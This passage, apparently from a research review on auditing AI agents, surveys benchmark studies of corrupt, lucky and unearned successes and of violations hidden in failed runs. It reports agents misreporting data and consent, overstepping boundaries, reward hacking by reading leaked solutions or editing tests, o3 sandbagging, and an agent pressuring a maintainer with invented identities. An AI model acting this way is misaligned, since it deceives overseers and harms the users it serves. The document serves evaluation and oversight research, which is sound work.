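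Confident wording is no more reliable a sign of a correct answer than a numerical confidence score. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters assessed 5,620 responses, many of them to questions that left out essential information. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% expressed no doubt, and hedging was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56).

Accepted outputs can also have a low error rate overall even when most of those in one group are wrong. In *DelistBench*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had models search the web to find out whether a company had announced by a certain date that a share would leave a stock exchange, and if so, when and why. A statistical model estimated each record's risk of error from signals such as the AI's confidence and its number of citations. The researchers set the threshold for accepting records so that at most 5%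 of those accepted in a calibration set would be wrong.

With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the system accepted 218 of 300 test records, and eight of those (3.7%) were wrong. Only 18 of the accepted records concerned companies that really had made an announcement, and all eight errors were among them. For four of the five AI models, every error in the accepted records involved a real announcement. GPT-5.6 Luna also exceeded the target error rate, with errors in 6.8% of its accepted records. A bank that used the system to find missing announcements would get its worst results on the cases it cared about.

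### Checking a random sample of accepted outputs

The company in the example could check 200 of its 9,000 accepted outputs at random, which would add a fifth to its reviewers' work. If 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong, the reviewers would find four errors on average. The chance of finding none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the company would almost certainly learn that errors are getting through. Its estimate of the error rate would be imprecise, since four errors in 200 give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5%, or roughly 50 to 450 wrong outputs among the 9,000.

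A small random check can miss a substantial error rate. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a language model to help build an answer key for data from clinical trial documents. Experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and agreed with the model on 35. They then reviewed 24 of the remaining items, chosen at random, and agreed on all of them. The researchers took this as support that the answer key was nearly as accurate as full manual annotation. But if one in ten of the remaining items were wrong, experts checking 24 at random would still find no errors about 8% of the time.

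*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) describes a more careful design. An AI agent labelled a large set of records, and people then reviewed all 35 records with a low-confidence label and a random sample of the full set. They removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels, but only about 4% of labels in the random sample. Low confidence was therefore a good sign of error. The researchers used only the random sample to estimate errors in the 849 unreviewed records, because adding the low-confidence records would have made the estimate too high.

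An auditor can still use confidence to decide how many outputs to check at each level. The auditor samples from several bands of confidence, then weights each band's error rate by its share of all outputs. In the example, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used this kind of sampling on two sets of exam-style questions. The models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated, but the method estimated their overall accuracy with little bias. In a setting like DelistBench, bands based on the type of case would help, because an auditor could check more of the records that report an announcement. The auditor would also need to check a random sample of the remaining records, since the model may have missed some announcements.

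A second model is a cheaper but less reliable checker. On the invented vocabularies, Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. In a comparison on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence, although a few of those questions may have faulty answer keys. Human checkers can make the same mistake as the model if they see only what it saw. Someone who checks the answer about the Trademarks against the reporting clause alone will probably approve it, because finding the error requires the page with the definition.

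## Agent runs that succeed while breaking rules or skipping checks

An agent can reach a correct outcome and still mishandle steps such as reading private records, changing bookings, submitting forms or telling people what it has done. Researchers who reviewed runs counted as successes found that many broke a rule, misinformed someone or skipped a check. These faults range from trivial to potentially harmful, so the rates are hard to interpret without knowing what each study counted as a fault.

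### Corrupt success in customer service

τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The score depends mainly on the end state, meaning whether the database finishes as the task's designers intended, although some tasks also require a particular lookup or statement.

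Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, checked the successful runs against six further conditions:

- policy compliance: the agent's actions follow the company's rules
- policy faithfulness: what it tells the customer about those rules is true
- execution consistency: it did what it claims to have done
- data faithfulness: it reports prices, dates and other retrieved data accurately
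- intent adherence: it respects the customer's stated wishes
- question fulfilment: it answers every direct question or explains why it can't

GPT-5, acting as a judge, scored each of the six conditions as 1 or 0. The researchers multiplied these scores by the benchmark's own score, so a success on the benchmark counts as a corrupt success if any condition scores 0.

In one run, a customer, Mei Brown, complained about a delayed flight and demanded the compensation due to a Gold member. GPT-5, acting as the agent, looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular". When she insisted, the agent passed her to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The run got full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and hadn't changed the database. It fails on data faithfulness because the summary contradicted the profile. The human colleague might well have trusted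 the summary and paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

Each agent attempted every task four times. "Four out of four" in this table is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The corrupt shares can be calculated from the two success rates.

| Domain and agent | Success | Success meeting all six conditions | Corrupt share of successes | Four out of four | Four out of four meeting all six |
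|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the ordinary score but clearly lost to it once the six conditions applied. GPT-5 stayed first throughout, but it was also the judge, and a model may grade its own way of working more leniently.

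Reliability suffers most because a single violation in any of the four attempts disqualifies a task. If each of GPT-5's retail successes had the same independent 73% chance of being clean, about 17% of tasks would pass cleanly all four times, but the actual figure is 24%. Violations therefore seem to cluster on certain tasks, or to be rarer on tasks the agent solves reliably.

Some runs passed by accident because of how the benchmark works. In another airline run, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules did not allow her to cancel or change. GPT-5 correctly refused and, after a long search, offered her a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also contained the marker ending the conversation, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The database stayed unchanged and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking,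 the run would have failed, because the task's scoring treats any change to the database as an error. The run still counts as corrupt because the agent tried to transfer the customer to a human after she had refused a transfer.

Faulty tasks may explain part of the corrupt share too. If the airline tasks Cao and colleagues used had the policy conflicts Kirgis and colleagues found, an agent could pass the affected tasks only by breaking the policy.

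### Serious and trivial violations

The six conditions carry equal weight, however much harm a violation does. In one airline run, the customer agreed to pay $69 and Mistral-Large-3 charged $209. In another, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. In a third, Kimi-K2-Thinking told the customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that a cabin upgrade is allowed. All three runs count as corrupt successes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest weighting violations by risk.

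*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports the highest violation rate in this literature, and severity matters even more in interpreting it. The paper tested AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check runs against them. For the airline in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its actions. AgentPex also predicts which tool calls a task should need and marks down runs that depart from the prediction. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

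Many of these violations are matters of form. In one perfect-score run, the agent cancelled two duplicate bookings at a customer's request. AgentPex marked it down for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, for remarking that the new itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. The airline's instructions forbid the first two. The extra lookup comes from AgentPex's predicted plan, although it would be a sensible way to catch a cancellation that silently failed.

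Of the 723 violations recorded in Claude's runs, 449 were for writing to the customer while calling a tool. One reading of the paper is that 128 of Claude's 140 runs broke this rule. If so, at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs broke it, and at most two of the 48 flagged runs among them broke only other rules. The 83% is therefore a poor measure of how often a successful run did something dangerous.

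The same tool did find more worrying behaviour. On seven occasions o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. In 11 cases Claude did arithmetic without the calculator its instructions required. The printed example, $248 + $259 = $507, is correct, but a later calculation might not be, and the final score would not necessarily show the error. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who are alerted to every stylistic slip will soon stop reading the alerts. They also note that AgentPex can penalise one mistake under two headings, which lowers the scores it gives.

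### Missing consent in patient advocacy

*BABA-Bench* counts fewer kinds of violation, and most of them matter to the person affected. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) built 47 simulated cases from the records of real patient advocates, who help patients get care that a clinician has recommended. The agent has to contact insurers, clinics and suppliers, find out who pays, and submit the right forms. As the agent takes each action, a program checks that it has the necessary permission, has confirmed the facts it relies on, and is not doing anything the case prohibits.

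Fourteen models made three attempts at each case. Of the 1,974 runs, 921 reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. Of these rule-breaking runs, 164 lacked a permission, 126 acted or made a statement without the necessary evidence, and 88 did something prohibited, with some runs in more than one group. Across all 1,974 runs, 82% of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent.

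In one case, the patient wanted a mobility scooter, and Claude Opus 5 got his permission to contact his primary care office. It then filled in the consent form and ticked a box confirming that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to withdraw it, though it had never raised either point with him. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and falsely said he had signed a consent covering the visit. All 16 runs that reached the required outcomes in this case made the same false statement on the form.

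Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but its clean rate, the share of runs that reached them without breaking a rule, was only 52.5%. Grok 4.6 had the same clean rate but reached the outcomes in 66.0% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in 14% of its successful runs, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5. With only 47 cases, the clean rates have wide margins of error, and the best model's rate is not significantly higher than those of the next five.

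Successful runs with a violation took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those without one, so agents were not breaking rules to save effort. When the same model had both kinds of run on the same case, the run with the violation was six steps longer on average. The models also often had the relevant guidance. When a model opened a guide on obtaining consent, it still had a permission failure in 29% of runs, compared with 39% when it didn't open the guide.

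The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% on light cases to 24% on standard ones and 45% on hard ones. The mathematics results showed a similar pattern, with right answers to harder problems resting on wrong steps more often. Here, though, part of the increase arises because hard cases offer more chances to break a rule. Vasudevan and colleagues graded difficulty with a formula that counts, among other things, the permissions an agent lacks at the start and the forms and operations it must complete. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking each rule would break at least one in about 10% of runs with two rules and 46% of runs with twelve.

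The agents tended to repeat their mistakes. When a model had a permission failure on a case, it had one on at least two of its three attempts 68% of the time. In seven hard cases, agents reached the outcomes 52 times but never without breaking a rule, almost always because of one permission that nearly every agent missed. The researchers had confirmed that each case can be completed without breaking a rule, and two models given a route for doing so completed more than 90% of their runs cleanly. But no human advocate has attempted the simulations, so we don't know whether an experienced person would miss the same permissions.

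*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in web agents. It attached policies such as "Never delete records" to tasks in business software. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average but 15.0% without breaking a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, though part of that fall may be because agents found some of those tasks harder to finish.

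Agents can also mishandle private data when nobody is trying to trick them. In a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, three agents carried out 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. Baek, Noh and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that no agent did everything both correctly and safely. Agents that completed a task often opened records they did not need or sent information to the wrong people.

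### How many violations judges miss

Most of these studies rely on an LLM judge, and they have checked the runs it flagged far more thoroughly than the runs it cleared. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with 124 of them (95%). In one of the other seven, the judge mistook the agent's refusal for an approval. They also checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments and confirmed 134.

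Reading the flagged runs measures precision, the share of flags that are right. Measuring recall, the share of violations that the judge finds, also requires reading successful runs that it cleared, and the researchers report no such check. The success rates imply about 165 cleared runs in the airline tasks. If the judge had missed a violation in a tenth of them, the corrupt share across the three agents would be about 47% instead of 42%. Reading a random sample of cleared runs would take a few hours and show how often the judge misses violations.

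The check on AgentPex has the same gap. People reviewed 15 of its verdicts on what agents said and agreed with all 13 that reported a violation. The other two reported no violation, which is too small a sample to estimate how many violations the tool misses.

People also disagree about whether a pass was earned. Two Scale AI researchers labelled 39 passing runs and agreed on 34. Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, since most of the runs fell into one group. The same person was harsher in all five disagreements. The LLM judges' perfect match with the human labels covers only runs on which the two researchers agreed, so it leaves out the hardest ones.

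Baek and colleagues tried to make judging easier by asking narrow factual questions. "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to check than a general ban on disclosing sensitive information. They also marked a safety question as not applicable if the agent never reached the relevant step. An agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it, and counting that as safe would reward incompetence. They still found differences in how the automated judges interpreted events.

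*BABA-Bench* avoids the problem by letting a program decide the grade, but the grade therefore leaves out the 134 rules of conduct in its cases that require a judgement about the conversation. The program also relies on a language model to translate the agent's requests into actions it can check. Vasudevan and colleagues tested that translator on requests from the known safe routes but did not measure its accuracy on the agents' own runs.

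### Lucky passes in software repair

A coding agent usually has no customer to mislead and no consent to obtain, so judging its process means judging how it did the work. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied runs on SWE-bench Verified, where a patch counts as correct if it passes the tests. They call a pass lucky if the process behind it was disordered or unverified, and they classified 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as lucky.

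They compare each run with other successful runs on the same task. A rule-based program first labels every action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. Reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards. The program then merges several passing runs into a reference graph. If two runs search for the same function and then fix it in different places, the graph has a shared beginning and two branches. Each passing run gets a score against a graph that leaves out that run:

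score = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × timing

Each part is out of 100. Alignment measures whether the run took steps in the graph in roughly the same order, and coverage measures how many of the graph's steps it took in any order. Timing compares the mix of activities in the early, middle and late thirds of the run. Coherence, before conversion to a score out of 100, is

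forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

A run with 12 transitions, made up of six forward moves, two backtracks and four blind retries, scores 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.5. A run that explores, edits and then tests without going back scores 1.

Passing runs with a score of 70 or more are "ideal", those below 47 are "lucky", and the rest are "solid". The researchers used a separate pilot set to choose weights that distinguish passing runs from failing ones, and 47 is close to the cut-off that best divided the two groups. A lucky pass is therefore roughly a passing run that scores like a failing one. The standard for a good process is thus based on outcomes, as it is in process reward models trained on final answers.

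Outcomes also determine which tasks the analysis covers. The researchers began with 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks. They need at least two passing runs to build a graph for a task, and they report that 47 tasks had enough. The analysis kept 1,815 runs (1,136 passes and 679 failures) and dropped 253 passes, 538 failures and eight runs with no recorded outcome. The two-pass minimum accounts for at most 13 of the dropped passes, because each of the 13 excluded tasks could have had at most one. The researchers normally merge five passing runs, but even a five-pass minimum would account for at most 52 of the dropped passes, and they do not explain the rest in the paper.

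The tasks that agents almost never solve are therefore missing, and lucky successes might be most common among them. Across the 47 remaining tasks, Sahoo and colleagues found no correlation between a task's failure rate and the average score of its passing runs. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't cover the tasks they dropped.

The lucky share ranged from 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, the third-highest rate, but 18.7% of its passes were lucky. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate, 34.9%, but ranked third on the average score of its passes. The order was the same on the 22 tasks that every model had solved at least once, which suggests that models with low pass rates did not rank well just because they solved only easy tasks.

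The overall rate depends on how the researchers build the graphs. In a later check, they rebuilt each graph from five passing runs, excluding runs by the model being assessed, and found a lucky rate of 8.3%. Thirty of the 47 tasks had at least one lucky pass available as reference material. Removing all lucky passes from the rebuilt graphs raised the rate to 9.2%. Neither change alters the main result much.

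### Whether an untidy pass is a fault

Sahoo and colleagues sort the lucky passes into five groups, and whether an untidy route to a working patch matters depends on the group.

| Group | Runs | What the agent did | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick fix and never tested it | 34,000 |
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated similar attempts until one worked | 857,000 |
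| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Covered little of what other passing runs did | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Kept searching long after it could have stopped | 1,377,000 |
| Different but valid | 15 | Took a sound route that the graph did not contain | 233,000 |

The agents in the last group did nothing wrong. In one run, the agent reproduced and confirmed a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, then fixed it and tested the fix. The run scored 37 because its steps overlapped little with the graph. Leaving out this group lowers the lucky rate to 9.4%.

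Brute force and excessive exploration waste tokens, whatever the quality of the patch. GPT-4.1 used 2.6 million tokens on a one-line fix to the web framework Django and kept exploring for 57 steps after the tests had passed. Repeated attempts are harmless in a disposable copy of the code, but they would be dangerous on a live database, where a failed attempt can't always be undone.

An agent that makes a correct fix in four steps without testing it saves money and scores no lower on the benchmark, since the benchmark runs the tests anyway. The missing check matters if the agent will also work where nobody else tests the result. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes, so a developer could reasonably treat skipping tests as a tendency of that model and require it to run them.

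The "incomplete implementation" label comes from automatic signals such as low overlap with other passing runs, and nobody reviewed the patches to confirm it. If the patches were incomplete, this would be the most serious group. One task, a repair to the Python library Requests, accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. According to the paper's descriptions, two passing runs on this task never edited the source code. Either the tests accept the unrepaired code or the record missed the edit, and the paper does not say which. If the tests accept unrepaired code, the benchmark is at fault and every pass on the task is suspect, even those from orderly runs.

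METR found in 2026 that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. That share is much larger than the 10.7% figure for lucky passes, but the maintainers judged the patch itself, while the lucky-pass figure is based on the steps the agent took. A maintainer can reject a patch that came from a tidy process or accept one that came from a chaotic process. For someone deciding whether to use an agent's code, a review of the patch is more relevant than a score for the steps.

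### Passes that were not earned

An agent can also pass by avoiding the task, as in the Ansible run, where it copied the developers' own solution. Such a run may be short and score well for tidiness, so Luo and colleagues ask whether the pass reflects the ability the task was meant to test. If it does not, they call the pass unearned.

The researchers call an unearned pass a "violation" only when there is evidence of a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. One violation occurred in a Terminal-Bench run where the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent tried a calculation with an invented constant that happened to produce those six characters, and submitted the result. In another benchmark, an agent fetched a web page that returned only its opening sentence, then claimed to have verified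 a painting's place on the page's list and added an unsupported gallery number. The researchers consider this pass unearned too, but attribute it to a weak grader because they could not show that the false claims earned the marks.

People who run a benchmark can use this distinction to decide what to repair. A violation calls for closing the shortcut, while an unearned pass without a violation usually calls for a better test. Some lucky passes are also unearned, such as a partial fix that passes because the tests are weak, but an agent that solves a problem by clumsy trial and error has earned its pass.

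The rate of unearned passes varies widely between models and benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 1.9% for GPT-5.1 to 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the violations involved reading the solution in the version history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they did not standardise the agents' access to that history or to the internet. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.8%.

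Closing a shortcut takes more than blocking the command an agent used. For one task, the researchers removed the solution from the version history and confirmed that the recorded command no longer worked. In one of seven new attempts, the agent still found a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the system. After the researchers removed that copy, no agent in a new round of attempts reached the protected material, and one passed honestly.

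Repeating a task with the shortcut blocked also shows how much the original success depended on it. In a task that required a digital model of an industrial robot, three AI models had each passed by finding a published description online. When the researchers blocked internet access and gave each AI model three more attempts, Claude Fable 5 passed once and the other eight attempts failed.

### Training on runs that passed

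Passing runs also serve as training examples for new agents. According to Sahoo and colleagues, collections such as SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith commonly select runs by whether they passed. This filter keeps lucky and unearned passes along with sound ones, and discards failed runs whose process was mostly good.

Unearned passes seem more dangerous than disorderly brute-force runs. In the training experiments described earlier, the lasting harm came from tricks that earned a reward on many problems, not from weak tests that accepted scattered wrong programs. Searching the version history for the answer is such a trick, whereas the disorder in a brute-force run differs from task to task. No experiment has yet compared training on the two.

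Removing bad runs may not be enough, either. Azarbal and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples without hacks, and it still hacked more, probably because of the reasoning in those examples. A filter that checks only the agent's actions would miss that reasoning.

It is also unclear whether tidier examples produce better agents. A run with a few wrong turns might teach a model how to recover from them, and a filter based on the AgentLens score would also remove valid but unusual solutions. Sahoo and colleagues propose a test, which they have not run, in which developers would train the same model on high-scoring passes and on an equal number of randomly chosen passes, then compare the results on new tasks.

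## What failed agent runs show that successful ones do not

An agent can break a rule and still fail at its task, and an audit that covers only successful runs will miss that violation. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how many violations such an audit would miss.

### Violations in runs that missed the target

The researchers, all at the security company dreadnode, built 30 computer-security tasks in which an agent was told to obtain a secret code without crossing a stated boundary. They designed each task so that the agent could get the code only by crossing that boundary. In one, the code was in a help-desk ticket that the agent's account could not open. The agent could read the code only by reassigning the ticket to itself, but the instructions prohibited changing a ticket's owner. An obedient agent would try the permitted routes,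 find that they didn't work, and stop.

Eight models made 1,440 attempts under these limits. A program found 227 runs in which the agent submitted the code, which proves that it crossed the boundary. An LLM judge read the other 1,213 runs and flagged violations in 331, for a total of 558. In 46 of the 331, the agent obtained the code but never submitted it. Some agents recognised that they had gone too far and went back to look for a permitted route. In the other 285, the agent crossed the boundary without obtaining the code.

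The share of violations that an audit of successes would miss depends on what counts as success. The program counts only submitted codes, so the audit would miss 331 of the 558 violations (59%). If the 46 runs that obtained the code also count as successes, it would miss 285 (51%). The judge also flagged too many runs. A security expert who could not see its verdicts reviewed 50 of the flagged runs and confirmed 36 (72%). If that rate holds for all 331, about 238 are genuine, and the shares fall from 59% to 51% and from 51% to 41%.

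This table gives the uncorrected counts for four of the models, each of which made 180 attempts under the limits.

| Model | Obtained the code when no limits applied | Violations in successful runs | Violations in failed runs | Share missed by auditing successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 17 | 37 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 58 | 60 | 51% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 8 | 36 | 82% |
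| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 8 | 16 | 67% |

Nemotron and Trinity rarely obtained the code even when they were free to do anything, so their few successes are weak evidence about their obedience. An auditor who checked only successful runs would find eight violations by each. Across all runs, Nemotron had 44 violations and Trinity had 24, although the margins of error for their violation rates overlap.

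Because every success in this design is a violation, an auditor who read only successful runs would report a violation rate of 100%. The rate across all runs was 39%, or about 32% after correcting for the judge's false alarms. Most real tasks can be completed within the rules, and Caldwell and colleagues expect agents to break the rules less often on those tasks. The share of violations that end in failure could also differ there.

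### Attempts that fail

METR had the same problem when it looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR started with unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. After finding cheating in three families of tasks, it read every run in those families and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. In a separate check on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR found three cases of cheating by reading the high-scoring runs, and a language model that scanned the transcripts found two more.

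CAISI also found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successful cheating. All 14 models in one of its evaluations tried at least once to guess the answer to a security puzzle without solving it, and the guesses never worked. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the tests, which had no effect because the benchmark restores them before grading. But a failed attempt to cheat doesn't always mean a failed run. An agent can edit the tests to no effect and also write a correct fix, and someone who audits only successful runs could still find the attempt by reading the steps.

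A failed attempt should not be ignored, since it may have failed only because someone else was careful. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, in ten of which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters, and a misconfiguration had made the task look impossible in some runs. Even so, a score that records only whether the agent solved the challenge would not show these unsanctioned actions.

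Baek and colleagues avoided rewarding weak agents for safety by not scoring steps the agents never reached. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which plants malicious instructions in phone apps, similarly leaves out runs where the agent was too weak to reach them. Suppose an agent reaches the instructions in 40 of 100 runs and acts on them in 20 of those 40. Its rate of unsafe behaviour is 50%, not 20%. Excluding these failed runs is justified, provided that the evaluator reports how many were removed.

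### Failures that hide ability

Failed runs can hide ability as well as misconduct. Kirgis and colleagues group the problems with pass rates under three inferences people draw from a score, and failed runs can undermine each one.

A score has internal validity if it reflects the agent's ability. In the 6,390 transcripts behind *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, one model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and the benchmark scored each refusal as a failure. The model often refused through the tool meant for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether it was able to solve tasks it had never tried. Faults in tools and grading also distort scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which performance rose by 10% once researchers installed missing software,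 and a grader whose strict rules for numerical answers understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Some failures are deliberate. In tests by Apollo Research, o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong because scoring too well would count against it.

On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, some agents wrote their own tests and made more partial progress when they did. Their final scores didn't reflect this progress because almost every run failed. A time limit can also cause a run that was going well to fail, so a small gain in speed may raise the score a lot.

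The third inference is that a capable agent is safe to deploy. In one METR test, o3 searched a coding task's metadata for a leaked solution and didn't find one. If such a run fails, it gets the same score as an honest failure. A failed run in which a coding agent deletes a whole branch of a project also gets the same score as one that fails because of a small typing error.

### The airline case study

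Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline with 13 models. They measured reliability as the share of tasks an agent solved in all five attempts. They looked for faulty tasks among those that agents solved less than 5% of the time and those that the more capable agents failed relatively often. A hard but fair task should favour capable agents, so the opposite pattern suggests a fault.

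The researchers used these cases to write instructions for two LLM judges. Each judge read the company policy, the transcript and the official answer, and decided whether a failed run should have passed. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand. In some, the official answer included cancelling a booking that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

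Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, and removing them raised average reliability from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents scored only 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, so removing those tasks was almost bound to double the average. The 40.0% is a fair measure of reliability on the sound tasks. The researchers did not repair the faulty ones and run them again, so nobody knows what the agents would have scored on them if the tasks' answers had been right.

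The number of faulty tasks is also a matter of judgement. The two LLM judges flagged 35 and 33 tasks, compared with the researchers' 25. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also among the researchers' 25.

The transcripts also showed a difference between models that the score did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally reliable overall, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Such a run would normally fail because the refund changes the database, but the score does not distinguish it from a harmless mistake.

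### Why failed runs are harder to audit

Failed runs take longer to read. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two benchmarks and found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer on average. Much of this difference seems to come from task difficulty, because agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks produce long runs whatever the outcome. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for every agent, but when it compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer in 263 of 416 cases.

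Failed runs also contain many honest mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from misconduct. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrongly assumed that it had been given the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating but accepted that the label was debatable, since there were no answers to steal. Caldwell and colleagues had five people label 100 runs for boundary violations, and all five agreed on only 68.

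Kirgis and colleagues advise auditors to match their method to how common the behaviour is and what they want to claim about it. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, an auditor needs only a few confirmed cases and should use a scan that misses as little as possible, since people can check the few alarms by hand. CAISI similarly recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers and removing false alarms later, and warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. But to show that a common behaviour makes success more likely, the auditor needs a classifier with few false alarms and few misses, because both can bias the answer.

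Anthropic ran a broad scan of transcripts after four incidents in which a misconfigured test had connected Claude to the open internet. It searched for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the scan works, though four is a small sample.

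When a behaviour is rare, it is also hard to measure how much of it a scan misses. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Even with so many flagged transcripts, it had trouble reaching its target of 100 confirmed violations, and its estimates of the share of violations the scan caught were imprecise.

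Kirgis and colleagues also recommend checking how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs before drawing conclusions. If nearly all the cheating is in failed runs, it has not inflated the score. An auditor can therefore leave out the failures when checking only whether agents earned their passes, but must include them to measure how often agents try to cheat.

### Sampling from both groups

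Developers often do the opposite and read only failures, because they want to fix them. The researchers who found the 30% refusal rate began with failed transcripts, which made sense because they were looking for bugs and hidden ability. But an audit of failures alone would miss the 227 successful violations in Caldwell and colleagues' tests, and the corrupt successes in customer service. Reading only failures can also distort a check of the benchmark itself. The LLM judges in the airline study were instructed to stop if a run had passed, so they could find faults that lowered scores but not faults that raised them.

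*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling both passes and failures, reading more of the rare categories, and checking runs that the scan did not flag.

1. Scan every run with a sensitive LLM judge, then divide the runs into four groups by outcome and by whether the judge flagged them.
2. Pick runs at random within each group, taking a larger share of the flagged ones.
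3. Have people label the runs without seeing the judge's verdict or, where possible, the outcome.
4. Multiply the violation rate in each group by the size of the group, and add up the results.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 runs, of which people read 200.

| Group | Runs | Read | Violations found | Estimated violations in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, flagged | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
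| Success, not flagged | 660 | 60 | 3 | 33 |
| Failure, flagged | 60 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| Failure, not flagged | 240 | 60 | 6 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 59 | 122 |

The estimated violation rate is 12.2%. Without the weighting, the auditor would report 59 out of 200, or 29.5%, because the sample contains so many flagged runs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* used the same weighting, but for bands of confidence rather than groups based on the outcome and the judge's flag.

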